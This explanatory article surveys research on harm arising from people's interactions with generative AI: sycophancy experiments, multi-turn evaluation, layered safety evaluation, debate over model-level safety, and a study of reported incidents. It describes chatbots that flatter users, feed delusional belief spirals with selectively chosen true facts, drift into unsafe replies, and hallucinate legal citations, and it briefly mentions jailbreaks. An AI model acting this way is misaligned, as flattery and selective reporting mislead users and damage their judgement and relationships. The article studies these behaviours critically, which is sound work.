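# Safety and harm in human-AI interaction with generative models

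## What interaction safety means and how it is studied

Interaction safety concerns the harm that can arise when people use generative AI, as distinct from harm that is visible in a system's output alone. A generative model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text, images or other data to produce new material in response to a request, or prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), which are generative models of text. Two research fields study interaction safety: machine learning (ML), which builds and tests the models, and human-computer interaction (HCI), which studies how people use computers and how that use affects them.

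Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend. The chatbot replies that their anger makes sense. Over its next seven replies, it sympathises, suggests that the friend may have been careless, and agrees that waiting for an apology is reasonable. None of the replies contains abuse, dangerous instructions or a false statement, and a reviewer reading the eight replies one at a time would pass them all. But the person leaves more certain that they were right and less willing to make up with their friend.

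*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this outcome in an experiment. Each of 800 people in the United States recalled a real conflict and discussed it with one of two chatbots for eight turns (a turn is a user message and its reply). One chatbot tended to affirm the user's actions and the other did not. Compared with the other group, people who talked to the affirming chatbot scored about 25% higher on feeling in the right and about 10% lower on willingness to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies higher and were more inclined to use it again.

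Many safety tests assess replies one at a time. In the 2025 study *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, an LLM graded each reply on a three-point scale. It was given a description of the user's situation but not the earlier conversation, so that impressions of previous replies would not affect the grade. This is a sensible way to check whether a reply suits the message just before it, but a poor way to detect slow drift over a conversation.

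Model-level safety is judged from a model's outputs or capabilities, without observing the people who use it. Interaction harm depends on how a person and an AI system affect each other, often over many exchanges. Google DeepMind's framework for safety evaluation makes a finer division, into three layers. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes a corresponding distinction between static and interactive evaluations. A static evaluation scores fixed inputs and outputs in isolation, whether or not a human does the scoring. An interactive evaluation follows an exchange over several turns to assess how the model adapts and what happens to the user.

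### Harm, risk and the people involved

Harm means damage to someone's health, relationships, judgement, livelihood or other interests. A reply that looks bad is not in itself a harm. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *EUDAIMONIA*, a test of whether chatbots flatter users, pose as human or try to prolong conversations. They treat a violation of their rules as behaviour that earlier research links to risk, not as evidence that anyone was harmed.

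Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, but safety tests often leave out both. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates, while just 36 distinguished more severe harms from less severe ones. The likelihood of harm also depends on how often people make each kind of request. In one of the paper's examples, Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of test requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hate or toxicity (95.1%), but hateful or toxic requests were nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations. Multiplying the share of requests that the model did not refuse by how often such requests occur gives about 1 message in 100,000 for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate or toxicity.

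The user is the person who operates the system. An affected non-user is someone harmed by an AI system that another person used. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a manager who trusts a model's biased judgement and makes a discriminatory hiring decision. The applicant is harmed and may never learn that a model was involved. The friend who gets no apology in the quarrel above is also an affected non-user.

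### What each field contributes

ML researchers supply benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks are cheap to run, repeatable and good for comparing models, but they mostly test for dangers that someone has already thought of. Yu and colleagues classed 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed as tests of predefined, known risks. ML researchers also do adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which a person or a program tries to make a model misbehave, and they develop the training methods that change how a model behaves.

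One of these methods, preference training, matters a good deal for interaction harm. People compare or rate a model's replies, and developers often train a second model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the chatbot to produce more replies that score well. This makes chatbots more helpful and polite, but it also rewards whatever pleases a rater at the moment of reading. That can include sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users more than the facts warrant. Participants in the quarrel experiment preferred the chatbot that left them less willing to make amends, so training on ratings like theirs would push a model toward replies that have this effect.

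HCI researchers study interaction safety through user studies, interface design, fieldwork where people use a system, and work with the groups it affects. Their findings sometimes overturn engineers' assumptions. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, describe the history of explainable AI, a field that developed ways to explain models' outputs on the assumption that people would then make better decisions. User studies found that explanations could make people rely on a model too much and decide worse. HCI researchers also ask who gets to define harm. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) treats the choice of test prompts as a judgement about what matters, to be negotiated with the people most affected.

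The two fields weigh evidence differently. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Sociotechnical researchers, who treat people, institutions and technology as one system, preferred human studies over automated methods more strongly than technical researchers did. Researchers in every discipline analysed valued human studies more than they practised them, in large part because of the money and time required. One interviewee had to abandon a study estimated to cost $300,000, while another estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000. The sample came largely from one conference on safe and ethical AI, so the results are weak evidence about ML researchers in general.

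### How risk builds up over a conversation

A low rate of bad replies can still mean a high chance of meeting one. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies contain a harmful nudge, meaning a remark that pushes the user toward a bad choice, and suppose that each reply is independent of the others. The chance that a given reply is clean is 0.99. The chance that 200 replies in a row are clean is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 13%. So the chance of at least one harmful nudge is

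1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87,

or 87%. Over 20 replies it would be 18%. Someone who chats every day can reach 200 replies within weeks.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If one conversation in a hundred consisted entirely of harmful nudges and the rest had none, the average rate would still be 1%, but only 1% of users would encounter any. If every conversation contained exactly two, all users would encounter them. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety in multi-turn conversations, uses a bound that holds in all these cases. The chance of at least one unsafe reply cannot exceed the sum of the chances for each reply. That sum is 20% for 20 replies, but for 200 replies it is 200%, so the bound is uninformative.

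In practice, a model's replies depend on one another. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models on 4,000 medical conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. The first reply was strictly safe in 2,915 conversations, but a later reply was unsafe in 1,789 of those (61.4%). Most of these failures came in the second reply. A one-turn test would have recorded all 2,915 as successes. Huang and colleagues found a smaller gap. Grok-4.7, the best model on their test, broke at least one rule in 32% of single opening exchanges and 39% of longer conversations. The rise is partly because longer conversations give a model more chances to break a rule, and the researchers had picked conversations in which ChatGPT started well but later made mistakes.

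In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that one bad reply from a chatbot makes the next more likely. They took simulated mental-health conversations, replaced the first seriously concerning reply in each with a calmer one, and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than in an unaltered copy of the same conversation, and the difference was still there five turns later. Safety does not always decline over a long conversation. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a baseline model kept high safety scores through conversations of 20 turns, while models that the experimenters had steered toward harmful traits got worse after the second turn.

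A deeper limit of counting bad replies is that harm can also build up from replies that contain nothing wrong. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled this mathematically in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. An imaginary user starts undecided about a false claim, such as that vaccines are dangerous, and revises the belief strictly by the rules of probability. In each round, the user voices an opinion and the chatbot reports one of two true facts available to it. Each fact is weak evidence, 1.5 times as likely if the side it favours is correct as if that side is wrong. A single fact for the false claim moves the user from 50% to 60% confidence in it, and passing 99% takes twelve more facts for the claim than against it.

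Suppose a chatbot has two facts to choose from in each round, and each has a 40% chance of favouring a false claim. If it picks at random, it reports a fact favouring the claim 40% of the time. If it always picks a fact to suit a user who voices the claim, it can do so whenever at least one of the two favours the claim, which happens in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²). As users lean further toward the claim, they voice it more often and hear more in its support. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of bias toward agreement. The share of users who became 99% sure of the falsehood rose with the bias, although every statement the chatbot made was true. Warning the simulated users about the bias lowered this share but did not remove the effect. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work on a careful reasoner, but it does not measure how often it works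 on real people.

### Four sources of evidence

Most of what researchers know about interaction harm comes from chat logs, randomised trials, simulated users and incident reports.

Chat logs record what people and chatbots actually wrote. They are the best source on how people use these systems, and large collections contain rare events that no laboratory study would catch. But logs lack a comparison group. If heavy users of a chatbot sound lonelier, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may use it more. Logs also leave out whatever happened after the person closed the window. The fullest records are hard to access because AI companies hold them, and the public collections are unrepresentative. WildChat, the source of the *EUDAIMONIA* test, consists of conversations by people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to ChatGPT.

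To establish cause, researchers need a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to different versions of a system or to none. Chance evens out the differences between the groups, so a gap in outcomes larger than luck would produce is evidence that the system caused it. But trials are artificial. Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they intended to do about a conflict right after one chat, not whether anyone later apologised. Trials are also slow and expensive, developers may replace a model before the results appear, and no ethics board would let researchers push volunteers toward serious harm. Quality varies too, and one policy specialist told Bo and colleagues that existing trials of human-AI interaction were "really methodologically poorly designed".

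Simulated users avoid the ethical problem. A researcher instructs an LLM to play a person with a given profile and goal, lets it talk to the chatbot under test, and usually has another LLM, the judge, score the conversation. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran 810 such conversations with nine chatbots, and their simulated users included some with psychosis, mania and depression. They also replayed conversations with one message changed, which is possible because no real person is involved. For the same reason, a simulation can show that a chatbot behaves in ways likely to harm someone but cannot show that it harmed anyone. The study's failure rates also don't estimate how often chatbots fail in everyday use, because the simulated users had instructions to provoke failures. Ibrahim and colleagues add that LLMs playing people from marginalised groups tend to reduce them to stereotypes.

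Incident reports, which include news stories, lawsuits and entries in public databases, are often the first sign of a harm that nobody had thought to test for. They can also describe consequences in a person's life that a chat log would miss. However, they cannot be used to calculate how often a harm occurs. The Human Line Project, which collects accounts of people who developed delusions during long chatbot conversations, had documented almost 300 cases when Chandra and colleagues wrote. Nobody knows how many cases went unreported, or how many of the people in the documented cases would have become ill anyway. Court complaints need particular care because they contain one side's allegations.

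### Agreement between raters

Three of these sources usually require someone to label text: this reply is harmful, that one is not. Researchers check the labels by having two raters judge the same items. Raw agreement can mislead when one label is rare, because two raters who call nearly everything harmless will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

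A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 replies. One marked 161 as harmful (15.3%) and the other 103 (9.8%), and they gave the same label in 92.57% of cases. If each had assigned the same number of harmful labels at random, both would have chosen "harmful" 1.5% of the time and "harmless" 76.4% of the time, for a chance agreement of 77.9%. Correcting for this gives κ = (0.9257 − 0.779) / (1 − 0.779), or about 0.66, which is respectable but much less impressive than the raw agreement of 93%.

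Mishra and colleagues also use "interaction safety" in a narrower sense, found in some ML work, that refers to whether a model's response to a given prompt is harmful. If a user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, the interaction is safe when the model refuses and harmful when it explains how. Distinguishing harmful prompts from harmful responses is useful for designing filters. Across nearly 42,000 prompt-response pairs, the prompt and response labels agreed only 50.46% of the time (kappa 0.06), mostly because models answered malicious prompts safely. But this definition applies to one response at a time, and a response counts as harmful only if it goes along with a malicious request. The conversation about the quarrel contains no such request, so all eight of its replies count as safe.

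## Google DeepMind's three layers of safety evaluation, and the dispute over where safety lies

A definition of safety that covers one response at a time leaves out what happened to the person in the quarrel and to the friend. In 2023, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a way of testing that also covers people and their surroundings. Their paper, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, sorted safety evaluations into three layers according to what the evaluator studies.

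At the capability layer, evaluators study the AI system itself, including its outputs, training data, and components such as filters. At the human interaction layer, they study people using the system, including how it affects them and whether it serves some groups worse than others. At the systemic impact layer, they study the system's effects on something larger, such as an economy, an ecosystem or a single hospital. Model-level safety belongs to the capability layer. Most interaction harm belongs to the human interaction layer, though it can also become systemic when millions of people use the same product.

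A team can work on all three layers at once, and can start on the systemic layer before a product exists by studying the effects of a comparable older technology. The layers also overlap. Red teaming usually measures capability, but a researcher who records how hard the tester had to work to extract something harmful also learns about human interaction.

### The root in safety engineering

The framework builds on system safety, an approach from safety engineering. In an older approach, engineers assessed a plant by working out how each component or step could fail in isolation, then treated the combined results as an assessment of the whole. This method developed in industries that handled hazardous materials in tightly constrained settings. Weidinger and colleagues, following the engineer Nancy Leveson, argue that it stops working when people and software interact freely, because harm can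 then arise from the interaction. Scoring a chatbot's replies one by one is much like assessing a plant's components in isolation.

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), three safety engineers at the University of York, have since compared their discipline with the safety work of AI companies. They call the companies' work "upstream" safety, which deals with what a general model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, largely apart from any particular use. "Downstream" safety deals with a product in its setting. Their example is a humanoid robot, which would need different safeguards in a care home than in a factory. In a care home, it may work close to frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way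 to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work.

Downstream engineers begin with a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump running at the wrong rate. They trace its possible causes and then write a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers used to look for breakdowns and assume that a machine working as designed was safe. They could no longer assume this with self-driving cars, so in recent years they have also had to consider what they call the safety of the intended function. The assumption also fails for chatbots, since one that flatters its users because its developers trained it on user ratings can be unsafe without having broken down.

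Judging safety in context takes a lot of work when a product has no fixed context. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to every wheel, to the rear wheels only, or to an axle. Analysing every arrangement is harder than analysing one actual car, and a general chatbot has far more possible uses than a motor. Weidinger and colleagues suggest starting with hypothetical uses, the riskiest first, and then monitoring how people actually use the system. This is workable, but some of the evidence will always come after release.

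### Misinformation at each layer

Weidinger and colleagues worked through one harm, misinformation, to show what each layer adds.

At the capability layer, evaluators can check whether a model's statements are true. The TruthfulQA question set, for example, measures how often a model repeats falsehoods it learned by imitating human writing. Evaluators also need to know how credible an output is, because a false output may mislead nobody. A generated video of a cat scuba diving is harmless because no one will take it for real, while a genuine photograph with the wrong caption can fool many people. Automated scores measure how closely generated images resemble real ones, but critics have found that some of these scores match human judgements of quality poorly.

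Evaluations at the human interaction layer test whether people believe the output. Researchers show participants real and synthetic material and test whether they can tell the two apart, or measure their political views before and after they read an AI-written argument. Several of the experiments the team cites found that AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-written misinformation. Experiments can also reveal side effects of a safeguard. When a platform labels some items as fake, readers may trust the unlabelled ones more, even those that are false. Testing the model alone would not reveal this effect, because the label is not part of the model.

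The systemic layer concerns effects on society, such as a general loss of trust in news. In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly dipped. The damage such an image does depends partly on how carefully newsrooms check it, which a score for image realism doesn't measure. Researchers at this layer might follow public trust in the media over several years, or estimate how much synthetic material is in circulation. One team compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with more and less access to a chatbot. The drawback of measuring effects on society is that the harm has already happened by the time it can be measured.

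### The 2023 survey and what has changed since

To see which layers researchers were testing, the DeepMind team and its reviewers collected every relevant evaluation they knew of up to 10 October 2023 that had been applied to a generative system. Most tested the capability layer, and 75% assessed text. Four dealt with audio and none with video. Of 83 evaluations of representation harms, meaning stereotyped, distorted or demeaning treatment of social groups, 60 (72%) covered only text. Even in this heavily tested area, disability, age, religion and class got little attention, while about one in six evaluations dealt with associations between occupations and gender, which they treated as male or female. Weidinger and colleagues stress that this distribution did not reflect any judgement about where harm was likely.

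The survey covers what one group of experts knew about, and the team did not claim it was complete. It may also understate work at the human interaction layer, because companies run a lot of user testing but have mostly used it to develop products and have seldom published it as evidence about safety.

Later reviews counted different things, so they cannot update the 75% or the 60 out of 83, but they suggest that work on the human side remains scarce. Yu and colleagues' review of 210 safety benchmarks found that most were aimed at predefined risks. Ibrahim and colleagues cite reviews that found most safety evaluations still score single responses to prompts written by researchers. They also report that studies involving human data made up about 9% of papers at AAAI and NeurIPS, two large AI conferences, between 2021 and 2023. *Brainrot* (2026), which maps the safety topics of AI publications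 from 2022 to 2025, describes discrimination and hate speech as a main concern of generative AI developers from the start, and identifies deskilling (losing an ability by handing the work to a machine) and addiction as overlooked. Both develop in the user, often slowly, and would be hard to find in a model's output.

Since the DeepMind team made its count in 2023, researchers have published trials lasting weeks and studies of very large numbers of real conversations, which the human interaction layer badly lacked at the time. The gap has probably narrowed, but it has not closed.

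### Is safety a property of the model?

If context decides whether a capability does harm, developers may be wasting effort when they try to make the model itself safe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor came close to saying this in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to click. The text itself is harmless, and the danger is in the web page or file, which the model writing the email has no access to. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, including marketing emails.

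The same problem arises whenever a user can withhold the purpose of a task. A request to answer an essay question can look the same whether or not it is somebody's homework. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. These users don't need to break the model's safeguards, so strengthening them won't help. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be placed where attackers use the output, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses in the case of phishing. They also think a company can detect misuse afterwards more easily than it can prevent it in the model, since an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account together.

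Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They at first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person depicted consented. Many developers refuse all nude images anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider that a worthwhile tradeoff. This correction improves the argument a good deal, because it shifts the question from where safety lies to how much legitimate use would be lost if a model refused everything of a given kind. Refusing to write any emails would block an enormous amount of legitimate use, while refusing all nude images blocks an amount that developers have been willing to accept.

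The essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents, and they exclude overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they accept that studying models makes sense. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that choosing between them takes skill and careful thought. The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor never called work on models useless. The two sides differ over whether model-level measures are the exception or one ordinary option among several.

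Some later technical work is closer to O'Keefe's view. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends combining controls on the training data, on the model's learned behaviour, and on the finished product's inputs and outputs, because each kind fails in its own way when used alone. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) addresses the missing context by proposing that companies verify who users are, for instance by checking their institutional affiliation. A system could then answer a biologist's question but withhold the same answer from an unverified user.

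Interaction harm fits neither position perfectly. The chatbot in the quarrel also lacks context, since it has only one side of the story and no way to find out whether the user apologised. But the user is not hiding a purpose from it, and some of the relevant evidence, such as the user's growing certainty, appears in the conversation. Flattery is also part of the chatbot's own behaviour, which its developers can change. A chatbot that flatters less can still give advice, so reducing flattery interferes with legitimate use much less than refusing to write emails does. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own reasoning, flattery looks like a good candidate for a fix inside the model. The main drawback may be commercial, since participants in the quarrel experiment preferred the affirming version.

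Their preferred defence also has no obvious counterpart here. An email scanner stands between the criminal and the victim, but nothing stands between a chatbot and its user. Verifying a user's identity would not help much either, because it does not show how the conversation is affecting them. Account-level monitoring would be more useful. A user's growing dependence might be visible only across months of history, although looking for it means reading, or having software read, very private conversations.

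O'Keefe is therefore right that some remedies for interaction harm belong in the model, since a developer can reduce flattery by retraining it. But Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on context still holds for the evidence, because only a study of people can show whether the retraining leaves them better off.

### The case for interactive evaluation

Ibrahim and colleagues describe how such a study should be designed. They find three faults in current tests. One is that most of these tests are static, so they cannot catch behaviour that appears only after several turns. In earlier work they cite, models sometimes began to express humanlike desires only after a few exchanges.

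Another fault is that evaluations assume a universal user. Researchers or paid online workers write most test prompts, and evaluators treat the results as if they applied to everyone. Real users differ in expertise, dialect and state of mind, and models adjust to them, so an average score can hide differences in how models treat users. Ibrahim and colleagues cite one study in which models' refusals of dangerous requests varied with who the user seemed to be, and another that found more toxicity toward African American English than toward Standard American English.

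The remaining fault is weak construct validity, which means that a test does not measure what it is supposed to. Weidinger and colleagues cite an older stereotype benchmark that scored associations between pairs of words, including the harmless pair "Norwegian" and "salmon". Better word pairs would fix a benchmark of this kind. Interaction harm poses a harder problem, because even a perfect count of manipulative sentences measures only the model's output, not whether those sentences changed anyone's decision.

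Their remedy is to write down the suspected causal chain before testing. A property of the model leads to a behaviour, and the behaviour has an effect on the user. Researchers can then see what to vary (the behaviour) and what to measure (the effect). The effect may be a psychological change, such as a new belief or mood, an action, such as following the model's advice or disclosing private information, or a difference in the quality of what the person and the model produce together. Questionnaires can measure some of these effects, and recorded actions are better for others.

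In the case of the quarrel, training on user ratings might make a model tend to take the user's side, which might then make the user less willing to make peace. Cheng and colleagues compared responses to test whether taking the user's side has this effect, but left open whether training on ratings had produced the tendency.

The setting of a test matters too. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish five modes in which people use a model:

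| Mode | How the person and the model divide the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | They work on a joint task together | Writing and refining a report in turns |
| Directive | The person delegates a task and the model completes it | Generating a marketing campaign |
| Assistive | The person stays in charge and the model supports them | Suggesting edits while someone writes |
| Cooperative | Each makes a separate contribution to a shared goal | The model draws charts and the person writes the analysis |
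| Explorative | There is no specific task | Casual conversation or brainstorming |

The mode of use affects what can go wrong and where to look for it. In directive use, someone may accept a finished product without checking it, and an evaluator can find the errors by inspecting the product. A casual conversation leaves no comparable product, so the evaluator has to examine the person. A researcher would learn little about either case from a test of factual questions.

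Ibrahim and colleagues offer a partial solution to the cost and slowness of trials with people. Once a trial has confirmed that a behaviour has a certain effect, researchers can use a cheap static test to check new models for that behaviour alone. This seems sensible as long as someone repeats the trial now and then, because the link between behaviour and effect may change as people get used to chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues also accept simulated users if researchers check the results against real people. Weidinger and colleagues were stricter in 2023, holding that evaluation at the human interaction layer always requires human participants and that simulated ones were too new to rely on.

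Even a good interactive evaluation doesn't measure most of the systemic layer. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that controlled studies of individuals can miss how AI changes institutions and professions. They also say that outsiders can't clearly see how companies and governments use evaluation results in their decisions.

### Where HCI and ML researchers agree and differ

Researchers on both sides now accept that safety depends on how people respond to a system. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) comes from the technical side and draws on control theory, the mathematics of keeping a changing system, such as an aircraft in flight, within safe limits. It treats safety as a feedback loop in which the AI's decisions and people's responses shape what happens next. Ibrahim and colleagues give a very similar account, drawing on HCI. The two sides still disagree, first of all about what "safety" means.

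Engineers have traditionally used "safety" to mean protection from physical harm. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI researchers have stretched the word to cover milder harms and new kinds of harm. HCI researchers often prefer a broad meaning. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, count inclusion, equitable access, transparency and accountability as part of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor called it debatable whether overreliance is a matter of AI safety at all.

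A narrow definition of safety gives evaluators harms they can set limits for, but it could leave nobody responsible for addressing loneliness and lost skills. A wide definition includes those harms, but it risks making the goal so broad that no test could show a system had failed to meet it. One approach from safety engineering is to identify the specific hazard before debating whether to call it a safety problem. Researchers can study a hazard such as "the user stops seeing friends" without settling that debate.

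Another disagreement is about harm from systems that work properly. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects that people equate safety with a model's reliability. *Contesting AI Safety*, an article in Tech Policy Press, points out that automated social services can harm marginalised groups in normal operation, even when they seem to benefit people in general. Maeda and Buening (2026) apply a similar criticism to chatbots that seem human in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*. They argue that the usual talk of AI safety treats interaction harms as malfunctions or user errors, to be solved with technical adjustments and disclosures. They would treat these harms as structural and have outside regulators oversee the companies. Their criticism fits flattery better than many other faults, because a company can profit from flattery that its users enjoy.

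ML researchers also tend to plan for the worst case. A red-teamer looks for any prompt that makes a model do something terrible, and a single success is a finding. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, when safety tests do involve people or several turns, they often assume that the user is malicious. Some public platforms turn red-teaming into a game in which players have a minute to break the model. HCI researchers are more likely to ask what happens to people who use a system as its makers expected. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, a law teacher made the related point that societies regulate planes and drugs to be safe in ordinary use, apart from what malicious people might do with them.

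McDermid and colleagues note that jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, have succeeded in tens of percent of attempts in some evaluations. Safety engineers may aim for one dangerous failure in a million operations or hours. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of attacks and the second a share of all use. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 includes an attack and that 20% of attacks succeed. That makes 2 successful attacks per 100,000 conversations. If the same chatbot flattered users harmfully in 1% of ordinary conversations, it would do so about 1,000 times per 100,000. The attacks could still do more harm overall, since one successful attack might kill people and most flattery does little damage. A developer therefore needs to test how a model responds to attacks and how it behaves in ordinary use.

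### Who decides what is safe enough

Weidinger and colleagues proposed that companies that build models have the main responsibility for testing capabilities, while companies that turn them into products test human interaction. Governments and other outside groups would often be best placed to assess systemic impact. Product companies would test interaction because they hold the data on how people use their products, but they also have the most to lose by finding harm there. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same incentive in the case of misuse, where a developer that discovers a danger it cannot fix must either hold back the model or admit to releasing it knowingly, and so is better off not looking. They want third parties to lead red teaming. Weidinger and colleagues likewise recommend that independent evaluators run some tests and keep them secret from developers, who might otherwise train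 their models to pass.

Companies already have a large influence on what researchers study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared papers on generative AI from 2020 to March 2025. The academic institutions in its sample published 3,578 papers, which received 78,858 citations, or about 22 per paper. The companies published only 1,527 papers, but these received 119,845 citations, or about 78 per paper. Citations are weak evidence that work is correct, but they do measure attention, which influences what other researchers work on.

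De, Lima and Zou studied how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic talk about safety in public, using 75 documents collected from the companies' websites up to July 2025. They used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language supports the authority of those who use it. They found that the companies described responsibility for safety as shared with users, governments and civil society, but were vague about accountability, meaning who must explain and answer for a harm that has happened. The companies welcomed regulation in principle but wanted it to be "surgical", in Anthropic's word, and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability rules.

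One of their examples is a Google document that discusses overreliance, the danger that people will trust an AI system more than it deserves. De and colleagues see this as part of a pattern in which companies pass some of the burden of safety to users. A more charitable reading is that Google is taking seriously a problem HCI researchers have long complained about, and the text alone is not enough to show which reading is fairer. The researchers found the documents by searching for words such as "responsibility" and "accountability", so the collection is weak evidence of how prominent those themes are in company documents generally. Public statements are also weak evidence of what a company does. The finding about accountability is more solid, since the search favoured documents that discussed it and the researchers still could not find a clear account of who would face consequences.

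*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, adds that the company's executives have presented safety mainly as a matter of catastrophic risk, and that this drew attention away from more immediate concerns such as lost jobs. If that is right, slow harms to ordinary users could also get less attention, although a company that warns of catastrophe can still study them.

Members of the public do not put the burden mainly on users. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), 11.6% of participants said that end users should deal with some of the potential harms, often by checking what a system tells them, and few named researchers or auditors. According to the study, users often lack the information they need to do this. Flattery is especially hard to check. A person can look up a doubtful fact, but someone whose chatbot has sided with them in a disagreement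 with a friend cannot easily find out whether it would have sided with the friend too.

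## A study of reported incidents: who is harmed, and how

Surveys of the public show which harms people expect from generative AI, while *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines harms that people have reported. It records what went wrong in each of 499 incidents, what harm followed and who suffered it. In most incidents, the way someone used the system contributed to the harm. The people harmed were usually not users of the system.

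### Choosing and coding the incidents

The incidents came from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. People submit incidents, usually based on news stories, and editors review them. Li and colleagues merged the two collections and kept only the incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They left out a third collection, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, because software compiles it and it defines an incident more broadly.

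Two of the researchers practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and discussed every disagreement until they settled it. For each incident, they recorded the kind of output involved (such as text or video), up to two harmed parties, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. The paper does not give a kappa (a measure of agreement between coders) for this coding, so readers cannot tell how often the two disagreed at first.

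When an incident involved more than two harms, the coders kept the two most severe. When a report did not establish whether anyone had come to harm, they assumed someone had. In one case, a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down. The report did not establish whether this was the wrong decision, so the coders treated it as wrong. Some of the 499 incidents therefore involve possible rather than confirmed harm.

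The coding produced three linked taxonomies:

- 14 failures, grouped by whether they arise in the design, development and evaluation, release or use of a system.
- 41 harms, in 12 categories.
- 7 harmed parties. Three of these interact with the system on purpose: individual users, organisations that use it, and its developers or deployers. The other four do not: individuals, organisations, communities, and society at large.

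Li and colleagues built the lists of failures and harms from earlier taxonomies and revised them as they read the incidents. One harm, the burden on magazine editors, fit no existing category. Several magazines had received so many poor AI-written submissions that they closed their online submission pages.

### The lawyer who cited invented cases

In *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a slide presentation of the study, Li and Bickersteth demonstrated the coding on incident 615 in the AI Incident Database. A lawyer in Colorado Springs used ChatGPT for legal research and filed a court motion that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Because of the false citations, the court denied the motion and the lawyer faced legal consequences.

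The coders recorded two failures, hallucination and improper use. Hallucination means that a model presents false information as fact. Improper use means that someone uses a system for work that needs professional training and does not check the result properly. The coders also recorded two harms, one to reputation and one to human rights and civil liberties, a category that consists almost entirely of damage to fair legal process. The harmed parties were the lawyer who used the system and the client, a non-user.

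Li and colleagues consider both failures necessary for the harm in cases like this. If the model had produced real cases, or if the lawyer had looked them up, the client would not have suffered. A test of the model alone could measure how often it invents cases but not how often lawyers check them, which depends partly on what the lawyers know about the model. A Canadian lawyer who cited invented cases in a divorce said she had not realised that ChatGPT could make things up.

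### Failures and the people they hurt

Failures of use contributed to 301 of the 499 incidents, or 60%. Failures of development and evaluation contributed to 118, failures of design to 112, and failures of release to 9. These figures add up to more than 499 because an incident could involve more than one type of failure.

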